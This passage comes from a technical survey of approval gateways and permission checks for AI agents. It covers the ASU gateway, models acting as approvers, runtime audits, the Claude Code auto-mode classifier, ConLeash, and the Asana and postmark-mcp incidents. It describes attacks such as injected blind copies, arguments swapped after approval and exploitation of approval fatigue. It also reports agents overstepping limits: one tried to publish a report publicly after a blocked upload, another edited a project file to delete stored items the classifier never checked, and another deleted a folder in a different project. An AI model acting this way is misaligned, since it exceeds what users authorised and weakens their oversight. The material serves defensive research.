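The other three comparisons differed because only ASU offered "allow similar". This option helped the approver who skimmed. The gateway did not extend a permission to a new recipient, so such attacks fell from 20% to none. For an approver who often approved without reading, they rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless tick also approved later calls.

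These tests could hardly have shown a benefit from the phone because the simulated attacker never took over the screen of the agent's machine. A coding agent that can run commands may well be able to reach a confirmation window on that machine, as Hossen's browser assistant could press the approval button. The phone keeps the decision away from the agent and holds the key for a signature that a third party can check. Both are good reasons to use a phone for a large payment, but this experiment doesn't measure their value.

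### Fifteen models as approvers

Some agent products now let another model approve actions in place of the user. Kodathala and colleagues therefore gave the approval requests to 15 language models from nine companies, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked a little suspicious. It saw each request in three versions: with only the agent's description, with the gateway's card, and with the card but no explanation. The models made 6,120 decisions in total.

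The models refused 30% of the attacks when they had only the agent's description and 98% when they had the card, and every model improved. All 15 approved the email with the blind copy when they had the description, then refused it when they had the card. The description left out the second recipient, so no approver could have caught the attack from it. With the card, the models did worst when an attacker had replaced a value with another plausible one, refusing 88% of those attacks.

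The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the card, but none when shown the descriptions. Of the 103 refusals, 88 objected that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of a report. The objection was reasonable, because the test messages contained placeholders instead of real text and the card displayed them. Without those 88, the refusal rate would be about 2%, and all the remaining refusals concerned a single payment whose memo mentioned an earlier credit. The placeholders can't explain most of the improvement on attacks. If every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of the attacks.

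With only 11 harmless requests in the test, it is still uncertain how often approvers would reject a harmless request. That will depend on how a real card displays long messages and attachments, which give an approver more to object to.

Removing the agent's explanation changed at most two of each model's 34 decisions. The models evidently used the gateway's fields, unlike the simulated approver who believed the agent.

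### What the proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks across an unlimited number of sessions. In their model, the agent chooses every call and explanation, receives everything the gateway returns and can send the gateway any message. Tamarin proved that ASU executes each approval at most once, and that the user approved every call that ran under an approval. The second result depends on three assumptions.

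- The user decides from the gateway's fields and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner of the phone can register the user's first passkey.
- The approval page shows the card that belongs to the challenge it sends for signing.

When the researchers dropped any of these, Tamarin found an attack. Without the first, a user who reads "send 5 to alice" can approve a payment of 500 to someone else. Without the second, the agent can register its own key and approve its own calls. Without the third, the page can display one action and obtain a signature for another.

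In the first and third cases, the signature still correctly identifies the call the phone signed, so a company could have a valid receipt for an action the user never saw or understood.

The proof is also limited to a model of the protocol and does not cover the gateway's 5,600 lines of Python. For example, it assumes that different calls produce different cards, which the researchers tested but did not prove.

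### Microsoft's digest-bound approval

Microsoft (2026) released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April to check agents' actions against fixed rules. The toolkit's approval design, adopted in June, is close to ASU's. According to Kodathala and colleagues, the toolkit's design computes a digest of the whole action, accepts each approval only once and refuses the action if a check fails. A language model's opinion can't replace a human approval where the rules require one. Kumar (2026) adds in *Loopjacking* that the design can require a chain of authenticated approvers, gives approvals an expiry time and checks the action again just before execution.

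Kodathala and colleagues call this gateway the strongest outside design they tested. It refused an action whose arguments had changed after approval, and adding a recipient changed the digest. They found two smaller problems. The toolkit writes some decimal numbers differently from the JCS standard, so a checker in another programming language could compute a different digest and refuse a valid approval, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. The toolkit also leaves limits on the number of open approval requests to the application, and a test program was able to open 50 at once.

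The larger difference is that Microsoft's design lets the application's developer decide what the user sees on the approval screen. It also doesn't require the approver to sign the digest. A developer could follow the design and still show the agent's description above the "approve" button, which would have the same weakness as the agent-written card in the AgentDojo tests.

### Ten runtimes that pause for approval

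Most developers get their approval step from a runtime, the software library that runs an agent's model and tools. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, testing nine and reading the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One runtime, smolagents, has no approval feature. Two others have two approval mechanisms each, which the audit counted separately. Not every test applied to every mechanism.

| Property | Measured in | Result |
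|---|---|---|
| Only the approved call can run | 8 mechanisms | 3 passed, 1 passed in part, 4 failed |
| One approval permits one execution | 7 mechanisms | 2 passed; 5 could execute again after a return to an earlier saved state |
| The runtime limits approval requests within a run | 7 mechanisms | None passed |
| A third party can verify the approval | 9 runtimes, judged from their code or interfaces | None passed |

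The mechanisms in OpenAI's Agents SDK, AutoGen and the MCP SDK passed the first test. Those in LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI failed it, though the researchers rate CrewAI's gap as minor.

In Kumar's tests, an administrator approved a transfer of 20 units to a known vendor, and the system then transferred 2,000 units to someone else. This happened in all seven releases of Agno that qualified for the test, and Kodathala and colleagues later reproduced it in a newer release. OpenAI's SDK refused the changed transfer in both versions Kumar tried.

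His results for LangGraph are less clear-cut than a "fail" in the audit suggests. The substitution worked only if someone other than the approver could edit the pending request, and an access rule that LangGraph supports prevented it. Four failures out of eight therefore show what these mechanisms permit, not the share of real applications at risk. Developers can close several of the gaps, but they first have to know that the pause alone doesn't protect the arguments.

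Kumar recommends rebuilding the complete action just before execution and comparing it with the approved one. ASU instead executes the stored call, so it doesn't rely on the agent's second copy.

### The same call with a different effect

Even an unchanged call can do something the user didn't expect, as with the 12 files added to the Drafts folder after approval. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent" and proposes a trial run of risky actions so that the user can approve their effects instead of the call.

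*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes a system called EffectMatch, which also ties an approval to the current state of the records involved. If a user approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval is no longer valid. This is stricter than ASU's digest, which covers the call's arguments but wouldn't normally include the vendor's status. Harmless changes may also void approvals, so the designer has to decide which changes should require a new one. A new bank account should, but a new comment on the invoice probably shouldn't.

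Nor does ASU's card give a file's history, a gap that Hossain and colleagues address with their ledger.

### When the gateway can't tell what a command does

ASU can show a useful card because each tool declares its arguments. But a coding agent's shell command may start a program whose effects are hard to predict. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) defines "consent integrity" for this setting with four conditions.

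1. A trusted program outside the agent describes the real action to the user.
2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go or what the action will permanently destroy.
3. The agent can't alter the screen or answer for the user.
4. No other action runs under that approval.

Nobody can fully meet the second condition, since no analyser (software that examines commands) can work out the effects of every program. Weng therefore proposes that the description must include every relevant fact the analyser can reliably extract. If the analyser can't classify an action, the user must see a label such as "uninspectable". The goal is to keep dangerous actions from looking safe merely because the software couldn't analyse them.

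This is a sensible goal, but it is a poor measure of how useful an analyser is. An analyser that labelled every command "uninspectable" would fully satisfy the second condition without giving the user any useful information.

Weng's prototype runs into that problem. It examines commands, describes them and ties approval to a digest, but it relies on the agent being unable to bypass it or tamper with the screen. It let none of the 22 attacks Weng wrote through silently, but it silently passed 10.0% of an outside catalogue of 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary system tools. It also labelled 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands "uninspectable", usually because the tool wasn't on its trusted list.

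All the silent passes involved tools on that list. A shorter list would catch more misuse but label even more normal commands "uninspectable". Better analysis can improve the trade-off somewhat. Weng cut silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%, partly by checking more carefully where commands write their output.

Web forms are easier to describe. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a browser that reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form that the agent is about to submit. It shows them on a card in the browser's own frame, where the web page can't change them, and checks them again before acting. In 24 test scenarios with a simulated user, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never succeeded with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, and the card wrongly blocked none. But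 the screen is on the same machine as the agent, so this protection depends on the browser and operating system staying secure.

### Too many requests

An approval step can also fail because it asks too often. If an approver wrongly accepts each harmful request with probability p, and the decisions are independent, an agent that makes k requests gets at least one approved with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

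If the approver wrongly approves each request with probability 0.2, at least one of 30 requests is almost certain to succeed. ASU locks out a requester after three refusals, which lowers the probability of success to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. This simple estimate is close to the 45% to 60% that Kodathala and colleagues measured against the approver who skimmed. To bring the probability below 5%, the approver would have to wrongly approve fewer than 1.7% of requests.

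ASU also merges identical requests, shows one card at a time in each session and allows six calls a minute. These limits also hinder honest users, since an agent that has misunderstood its task three times can be locked out just when the user has corrected it.

Asking less often reduces fatigue but leaves more actions to the policy. In one scripted attack, the agent made ten payments of $50, each too small to need approval. The attack always succeeded when the policy had no limit on the total, and never succeeded when the policy required a new approval after $200 in ten minutes. In another attack, the agent falsely claimed that the user had asked it to save something to its memory, and the policy allowed the save. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for such claims, under which permission has to come from a trusted record. Under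 this rule, a document that contains the word "approved" can't authorise anything, however the agent copies or summarises it.

A cautious gateway can overwhelm the user with approval requests even when there is no attacker. Weng's prototype would have asked for approval of 95.9% of the normal commands, which gives users good reason to stop reading the requests.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated approval fatigue with an approver who became more likely to say yes after each request. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about everything, compared with 62% when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, the rate was 31%, but most of those successes were actions it no longer asked about. The ranking of these policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so choosing between them requires data on how real users respond.

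## Claude Code's permission prompts: how much a real approval is worth

Kodathala and colleagues had to assume how quickly people tire of approval requests. Anthropic has measured how often people catch a dangerous request in Claude Code, its coding agent, which originally asked the developer before it ran commands or changed files. Here the client reports approvals truthfully, so a reported approval means someone did press the button. In the earlier notation, c = 1 is true, and the question is how much the server can infer from it.

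### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode on the same commands. In auto mode, a model called the classifier decides in place of the user.

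| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic gives the totals and the figures for the two cases where the testers and the classifier disagreed. The other figures can be calculated from these. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. This suggests that asking a person as well would catch very few additional commands.

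The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Fatigue probably explains the drop, though the testers who answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic was measuring its own product, which it was about to make the default for most individual and team plans. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer might look harder at a command aimed at a real production system. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. A more serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this study, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

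### Why a 97% approval rate shows little by itself

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of them are clicking by reflex, while acknowledging that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 3% of requests should be refused, a perfectly careful reviewer and someone who refuses 3% at random would both approve 97%. We can tell them apart only if we know which requests were dangerous, as we do in the experiment, where every planted command should have been refused.

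Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they don't approve everything. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder.

Developers have sensible reasons for approving many requests quickly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2% were more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. However, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approve by default and 33.6% said they have become less careful over time. The 47.7% figure may be too high, since people tend to overstate how careful they are.

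Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approve at least one kind of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

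People can do much better than 13.6% in easier conditions. In Yan's experiment, those who approved each action separately blocked 60% of the actions outside the assigned work. They had only 18 actions to judge, the prompts described each one in plain language, and supervising the agent was their whole task. Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done, which is closer to how people use Claude Code.

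### How the classifier decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier doesn't check tools that only read or search. It also doesn't check edits to files inside the project, because developers can review those through version control. It checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes elsewhere on the machine, unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows them.

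The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its own actions. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, because injected instructions usually arrive there. The models that judged requests for ASU also did far better when shown the call than when shown the agent's description of it. But without the removed text, the classifier often can't tell where a value came from. For example, if the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have looked up the ID or invented it.

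A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage then reasons about whatever the first one flagged.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff: harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user authorised: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

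The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is the most relevant because it comes from real mistakes, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user said "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. A file store that treats "clear out old drafts" as permission to delete 400 files makes the same mistake.

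When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops the process if it is running unattended. The limit matters because an agent can respond to an obstacle by trying something worse. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, which the classifier blocked. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach, which would give the agent a clearer limit than a plain "no".

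Anthropic's other evidence for auto mode is weaker than the experiment. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In an outside evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks turned off, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

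### Commands that look ordinary

An independent test produced a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or code branches. For each request, they defined which items the agent was allowed to change. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes.

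| | Forbidden changes that auto mode allowed | Permitted changes that it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| File edits, which the classifier never sees | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| Changes that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

A model decided which changes were forbidden, and a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44.

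Nearly half of the misses came from the exemption for file edits. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them. Anthropic's reason for the exemption is that developers can review edits later, but this doesn't help much if an edit immediately affects a live system. The agent was using the tool it had, not trying to avoid the classifier, but the system still didn't meet Anderson's requirement that a check run on every access.

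The rest of the gap between the two studies comes mainly from the tasks. Anthropic's planted commands were obviously dangerous, so its test measured whether the classifier recognises harm. The independent test by Ji and colleagues measured whether it can work out what the user meant. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the same ticket has another, very similar job that the agent must leave alone. Cancelling either job is a routine command, and the classifier doesn't see the query results that would show whose job it is. Ji and colleagues caution that their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They also didn't test people on these tasks, so the 81% isn't evidence that a human approver would have done better.

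The requests probably also lacked enough information to determine what was permitted, although Ji and colleagues describe the permitted items as following mechanically from the wording. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of three products and found that 132 of 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in earlier tool results. When the study resubmitted Claude Code's 24 forbidden actions with the limits written into the request, the checker missed 8% of them instead of 67%, and wrongful blocks of permitted actions fell from 42% to 2%. The sample is small, but most of the failure seems to come from unwritten limits.

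The classifier gives great weight to what the user writes. *Ajar* (2026) reports that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction for the call was in the user's message. This is reasonable if the user wrote the message and meant it. But the classifier would presumably give the same weight to an instruction that the user copied from a web page without reading it.

### What "always allow" covers

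Even a careful approval can cover calls that the person never saw. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts turned off. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on, because they would let commands skip the classifier.

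*Options, Not Clicks*, Li and colleagues' paper on ConLeash, shows how this happens with MCP tools. A user asks an agent to answer a product enquiry. The agent requests permission to search the sales folder for prices, and the user, tired of prompts, chooses "always allow". Later the agent uses the same tool to search the user's entire home directory. The client doesn't prompt again, because it recorded permission for the tool, not just for the sales folder. If the user has given the email tool the same permission, the agent can send what it finds to anyone.

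A user who chooses "always allow" has seen tool T with one set of arguments x, but the client treats the answer as approval of T with any arguments. This is the opposite of effect binding. Someone who chooses "always allow" when an assistant asks to delete a folder of temporary files has also approved the deletion of Drafts, and the client can truthfully report that the user allowed the tool.

ConLeash offers narrower choices, such as this file, this folder or the whole project. Let l be the source of a call's data, m their destination, τ their sensitivity and E the call's effects, such as reading or deleting. A later call runs without a prompt only if all four parts fit inside something the user has already approved:

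l ⊑ l′, m ⊑ m′, τ ⊆ τ′ and E ⊆ E′,

where the marked letters describe the approved boundary and ⊑ means "lies within". Permission to read the sales folder therefore covers another price list in that folder. It doesn't cover deleting the list or searching the home directory.

Li and colleagues also replayed their 50 real sessions, which came from six developers, through existing methods of approval.

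| Method | Crossings detected (of 291) |
|---|---|
| "Always allow" for a tool or server | 0 |
| Auto mode | 6 |
| ConLeash | 278 |

In one session an agent working on project A deleted a folder in project B, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary local file operation. The comparison favours ConLeash, because the researchers defined a crossing by the same boundaries their program tracks. They acknowledge that auto mode is instead meant to stop actions that are risky in themselves. Many of the crossings were probably harmless, and the user might well have approved them.

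Sixteen people also tried ConLeash. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% under ordinary "always allow" prompts, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. Because the permissions were narrow, participants gave up less control by granting them. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls through without a prompt. It enforced 45 of the 48 fixed prohibitions that participants wrote in their own words. The other three failed because they were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos".

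When ConLeash detects a crossing, though, it normally just shows the user another prompt, and the study doesn't report how many harmful calls participants refused. Before the study, 3 of the 16 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. Fewer and more specific prompts should help, but nobody has repeated Anthropic's experiment with them. ConLeash also relies on a language model to describe each call. This takes 4.69 seconds unless the answer is already stored, and a wrong description can put a call inside the wrong boundary.

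Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may reflect fatigue. A client that learned permissions from repeated approvals would give an agent the most authority over actions whose prompts the user had stopped reading.

### What a server can infer from "approved"

Suppose 1% of the calls that reach a prompt are clearly dangerous, and people approve 97% of all calls and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. Then

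P(dangerous | approved) = 0.01 × 0.864 / 0.97 ≈ 0.9%.

The approval lowers the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 112. After 50 prompts, when people approve about 95% of dangerous commands, it lowers the risk hardly at all. A refusal tells the server more, because

P(dangerous | refused) = 0.01 × 0.136 / 0.03 ≈ 4.5%.

With the classifier's measured error rates, about 0.1% of the calls it allows would be dangerous. These figures are rough because they combine an experiment with ordinary use and the 1% is invented. But they suggest that a server should always act on a "no" and be much slower to relax a limit because of a "yes".

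The calculation applies to commands that anyone could recognise as dangerous. A person's approval can be worth much more when the danger is that the agent has chosen the wrong drafts, because the person knows which drafts they meant and the classifier and server don't have that information. This holds only if the prompt shows which drafts the agent has chosen and the person reads it.

A server also needs to know what kind of approval it has received. An honest client could mean any of these.

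| What happened in the client | What "approved" tells the server |
|---|---|
| The person approved this call | They had a chance to object, but may not have read it |
| An "always allow" rule matched | They once approved this tool, perhaps with very different arguments |
| The classifier allowed the call | A model found no reason to block it, and probably no person saw it |
| Prompts were turned off | The person accepted the agent's calls in advance, without seeing them |

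A single "confirmed" field can't distinguish these cases. The client could report which one applies, and a server might reasonably accept the first for actions it would refuse under the others. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but this helps only if they read more carefully than the testers did. For the Drafts folder, a truthful "approved" is enough reason to move 400 files to a bin for 30 days, but not to delete them permanently.

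## Asana and postmark-mcp: when the server is the weak point

Every server-side limit depends on correct code and an honest operator. A file store that promises to keep deleted files for 30 days, for example, protects its users only if its code does keep them. Two incidents in 2025 show how each condition can fail. Asana, which makes project-management software, released an official MCP server with a fault that could expose one customer's data to another. Someone also published an unofficial email server called postmark-mcp, then changed it to copy users' email to an outside address.

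### Asana's fault

Asana released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 as an opt-in feature. Employees could use it to ask an assistant for their unfinished tasks or the status of a project. CSO reported that Asana described the server on its web page as an "experimental beta tool" and warned of bugs. On 4 June the company found a bug that, according to its notice to customers, "could have potentially exposed certain information" to MCP users at other organizations. UpGuard (2025), a security firm that quotes the notice, thinks the bug had been there since the first release, which would mean 34 days of possible exposure.

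The incident affected roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. According to the notice, the exposure was limited to what "the MCP user" had permission to see. That user is probably the person whose data leaked, because Asana offered each company a list of its own users whose data others might have read. If so, an employee with access to every project put much more data at risk than one with access to two.

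UpGuard found no indication that anyone exploited the bug or viewed another company's data. The Coalition for Secure AI describes data actually crossing between organisations, but Asana's statements don't support that.

Asana took the server offline quickly but was slow to explain why. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's status updates, lists "maintenance" from 5 June and doesn't mention a bug until 16 June. Asana also notified affected customers that day, 12 days after it discovered the bug. Customers had no reason to check their logs during those 12 days, though UpGuard praises the company's transparency. The server returned on 17 June. Asana had reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. It also asked them to delete any data that belonged to someone else.

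### Keeping customers apart on one server

Asana's incident report did not explain the coding error, as Lyons noted, so this example shows only one way such a fault can arise. Suppose a server saves recent answers to avoid repeating work and files each one under the text of the request. Anna, at one company, asks for "tasks due this week". Ben, at another company, asks the same question a minute later and receives Anna's tasks. Ben's token is valid, so it passes all the usual checks.

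The server should instead file each answer under the organisation, the user and the request, and take the first two from the verified token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends this for saved state such as shopping baskets, where the key would combine the user's identity with the basket's identifier. A server can also run a last check before it sends anything. If o(r) is the organisation that owns record r, and o(t) the organisation that token t belongs to, the server may return r only when

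o(r) = o(t).

This check is short enough to test thoroughly, and it catches a mix-up no matter where in the server it began. Running a separate copy of the server for each customer would also prevent this particular mix-up, but it would cost more.

No approval prompt could have revealed the fault. Ben would have approved a harmless request to read his own tasks, and Anna would have seen no prompt because she took no part in his call.

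### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark delivers email for other companies' applications. In September 2025 a package with its name appeared on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software, and let assistants send email through Postmark. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had never published an MCP server on npm. By its account, the impersonator won users' confidence with 15 harmless releases. The next one, 1.0.16, contained a backdoor, which sent blind copies of users' emails to an outside server.

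The harmless versions of postmark-mcp may have had only two days to build trust. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and version 1.0.16, which added the backdoor, to 17 September. The firm Koi Security found the backdoor, a single line of code, and public malware databases listed the package on 26 September.

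The number of victims is unknown. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* gives 1,500 downloads a week, and Paubox counts 1,643 in total before the package was removed from npm. Downloads are a poor measure of users, since one developer may install a package several times and automated systems download packages too. Some downloads would also have been of earlier, harmless versions.

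Removing the package from npm did not uninstall it from users' computers. Postmark told users to uninstall it, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions &gt;=1.0.16* (2025) advised anyone who had used it since mid-September to assume exposure.

### Approving the call but not the program

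Suppose a user approves a call q, which sends a report to their boss. Let f₁₅ and f₁₆ be the programs in versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16. Then

f₁₅(q) = {email to boss}

f₁₆(q) = {email to boss, copy to stranger}.

The call and its digest H(q) are the same in both cases. A careful user, a perfect approval card and a signature from the user's phone would confirm that the user wanted q. But the server added the blind copy after the approval, so the card could not show it, unlike in the attack on the Agent Step-Up gateway, where the agent had put the copy into the call.

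The server also writes the result, so it can accurately report that it sent the email to the boss and omit anything else it did. Postmark's delivery log was a better place to check because the impersonator didn't control it.

Postmark's service also received each message with the extra recipient, so a limit there could have blocked the copy. If an email service lets a customer restrict a credential to recipients at chosen domains, it can refuse a copy addressed to any other domain, whatever the MCP server does. Server-side enforcement can therefore protect users from a dishonest server, as long as a different server does the enforcing.

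### How servers label their own tools

Clients have to decide which tool calls need the user's confirmation, and MCP lets servers help by attaching annotations to their tools. Four of these annotations describe what a tool does. They are all optional, and each defaults to the riskier value if the server omits it.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
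| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the prompt if true |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something | True | Warn the user if true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties or content | True | Treat its output with suspicion if true |

By default, a tool with no annotations counts as one that may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and may return text from strangers. Many servers omit the annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

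During the original review, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use an annotation it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. Under the specification's compromise, clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers, but each client decides which servers to trust. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, most clients treat installing a server as trusting it, and by that standard everyone who installed postmark-mcp trusted it.

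### A deletion without a prompt

A label can also be wrong by mistake. Suppose a user runs a file server on their own computer, and it describes one of its tools like this:

```json
{ "name": "scan_folder",
  "description": "Finds old files in a folder",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "folder": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["folder"] },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true } }
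```

The label was right when the developer wrote it. A later version also deletes any file that nobody has changed for 90 days, but the developer forgot to update the description and label. The user then types "clear out old drafts".

1. The model wants to show the user which drafts are old before it deletes any, so it proposes scan_folder for the Drafts folder.
2. The client skips prompts for read-only tools and sends the call.
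3. The server deletes 150 of the 400 files, namely the 60 old drafts and the 90 misfiled contracts, which nobody has edited since the parties signed them. It returns their names as a list.
4. The model shows the list and asks which files to delete. The user picks the 60 drafts, but all 150 files are already gone.

The model and the user were both careful, and the client followed the label. Ignoring the label might not have saved the contracts. The user would have seen a prompt about scanning the Drafts folder, because the same server supplies the prompt's wording, and most people would have agreed.

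If 160 of a user's 200 calls a day go to tools labelled read-only, ignoring the labels raises the number of prompts from 40 to 200. Users probably answer less carefully when they see more prompts, as in Anthropic's experiment. A sensible compromise is for the client to act on a cautious label from any server, but on a reassuring one only from a server it has a separate reason to trust. A false "read-only" label can lead to the loss of 90 contracts, which is worse than the unnecessary prompt caused by a false "destructive" label.

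Operating system permissions are a firmer solution. If the client starts the file server with permission to read the folder but not change it, the deletion fails regardless of the label. The blog post makes the same distinction between hints, which inform a decision, and contracts, which something else has to enforce.

### What the client still has to check

| Client's check | Asana's fault | postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | Mislabelled scan_folder |
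|---|---|---|---|
| Use only servers listed in the service's own documentation | No help | Prevents it | No help if the vendor made the mistake |
| Limit the data and access the server gets | Less can leak | Less can leak | Fewer files at risk |
| Isolate a local server | No help | Little help | Prevents it, with read-only access |
| Review updates before installing them | No help | Prevents it for users of older versions | Helps if the reviewer finds the deletion |
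| Ask again when a tool's description changes | No help | Probably no help | No help |

A server's popularity is weak evidence that its publisher is honest. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes a campaign that published fake tools for two cryptocurrency exchanges. One of its repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might run. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 appeared to come from an account farm. A marketplace listing isn't good evidence either. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security firm OX found no vetting across 15,465 listed servers.

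The service's own documentation is a better guide, and it would have exposed postmark-mcp as an impostor. But it would have directed Asana's customers to the faulty server. Only companies that hadn't connected to the new beta feature were unaffected.

An email server has to receive the messages it sends, so the client can't withhold them. But a company can send password-reset links through another system, and it can connect an assistant to Asana through an account that covers only the projects the assistant needs. Both measures limit the data at risk, even if nobody knows about the fault in advance.

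**Isolation of local servers.** A local server runs with the user's own permissions and can do harm before any tool call. In a test of one fake exchange tool, the malware fetched its main component about 18 seconds after the server started, before the agent had called any tool, so prompts for tool calls came too late to prevent it.

Clients can also ask for approval earlier, when a server is installed. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires clients that install local servers with one click to show the exact command in full, warn that it may be dangerous and wait for the user's approval. This exposes a malicious command, but a dishonest server can start with an ordinary one. The remaining risks Delimarsky lists include commands that look legitimate and users who approve despite the warning.

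MCP's guidance recommends a sandbox, which restricts the files, network connections and other resources a server can reach. An exchange tool that can't read the browser's saved passwords or write outside its own folder can steal much less. The Coalition for Secure AI warns against relying on ordinary containers as a strong boundary and suggests additional isolation.

A sandbox would have done little against postmark-mcp. The package had to connect to Postmark's service to work, and BCC is an ordinary email field, so a rule that allowed connections only to Postmark would have let the blind copy through.

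A server can change its list of tools at any time. Under the specification, servers SHOULD notify subscribed clients of changes, but a dishonest operator has no reason to. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most clients don't ask for approval again when a tool's description changes. The user's earlier approval then applies to a description they haven't read.

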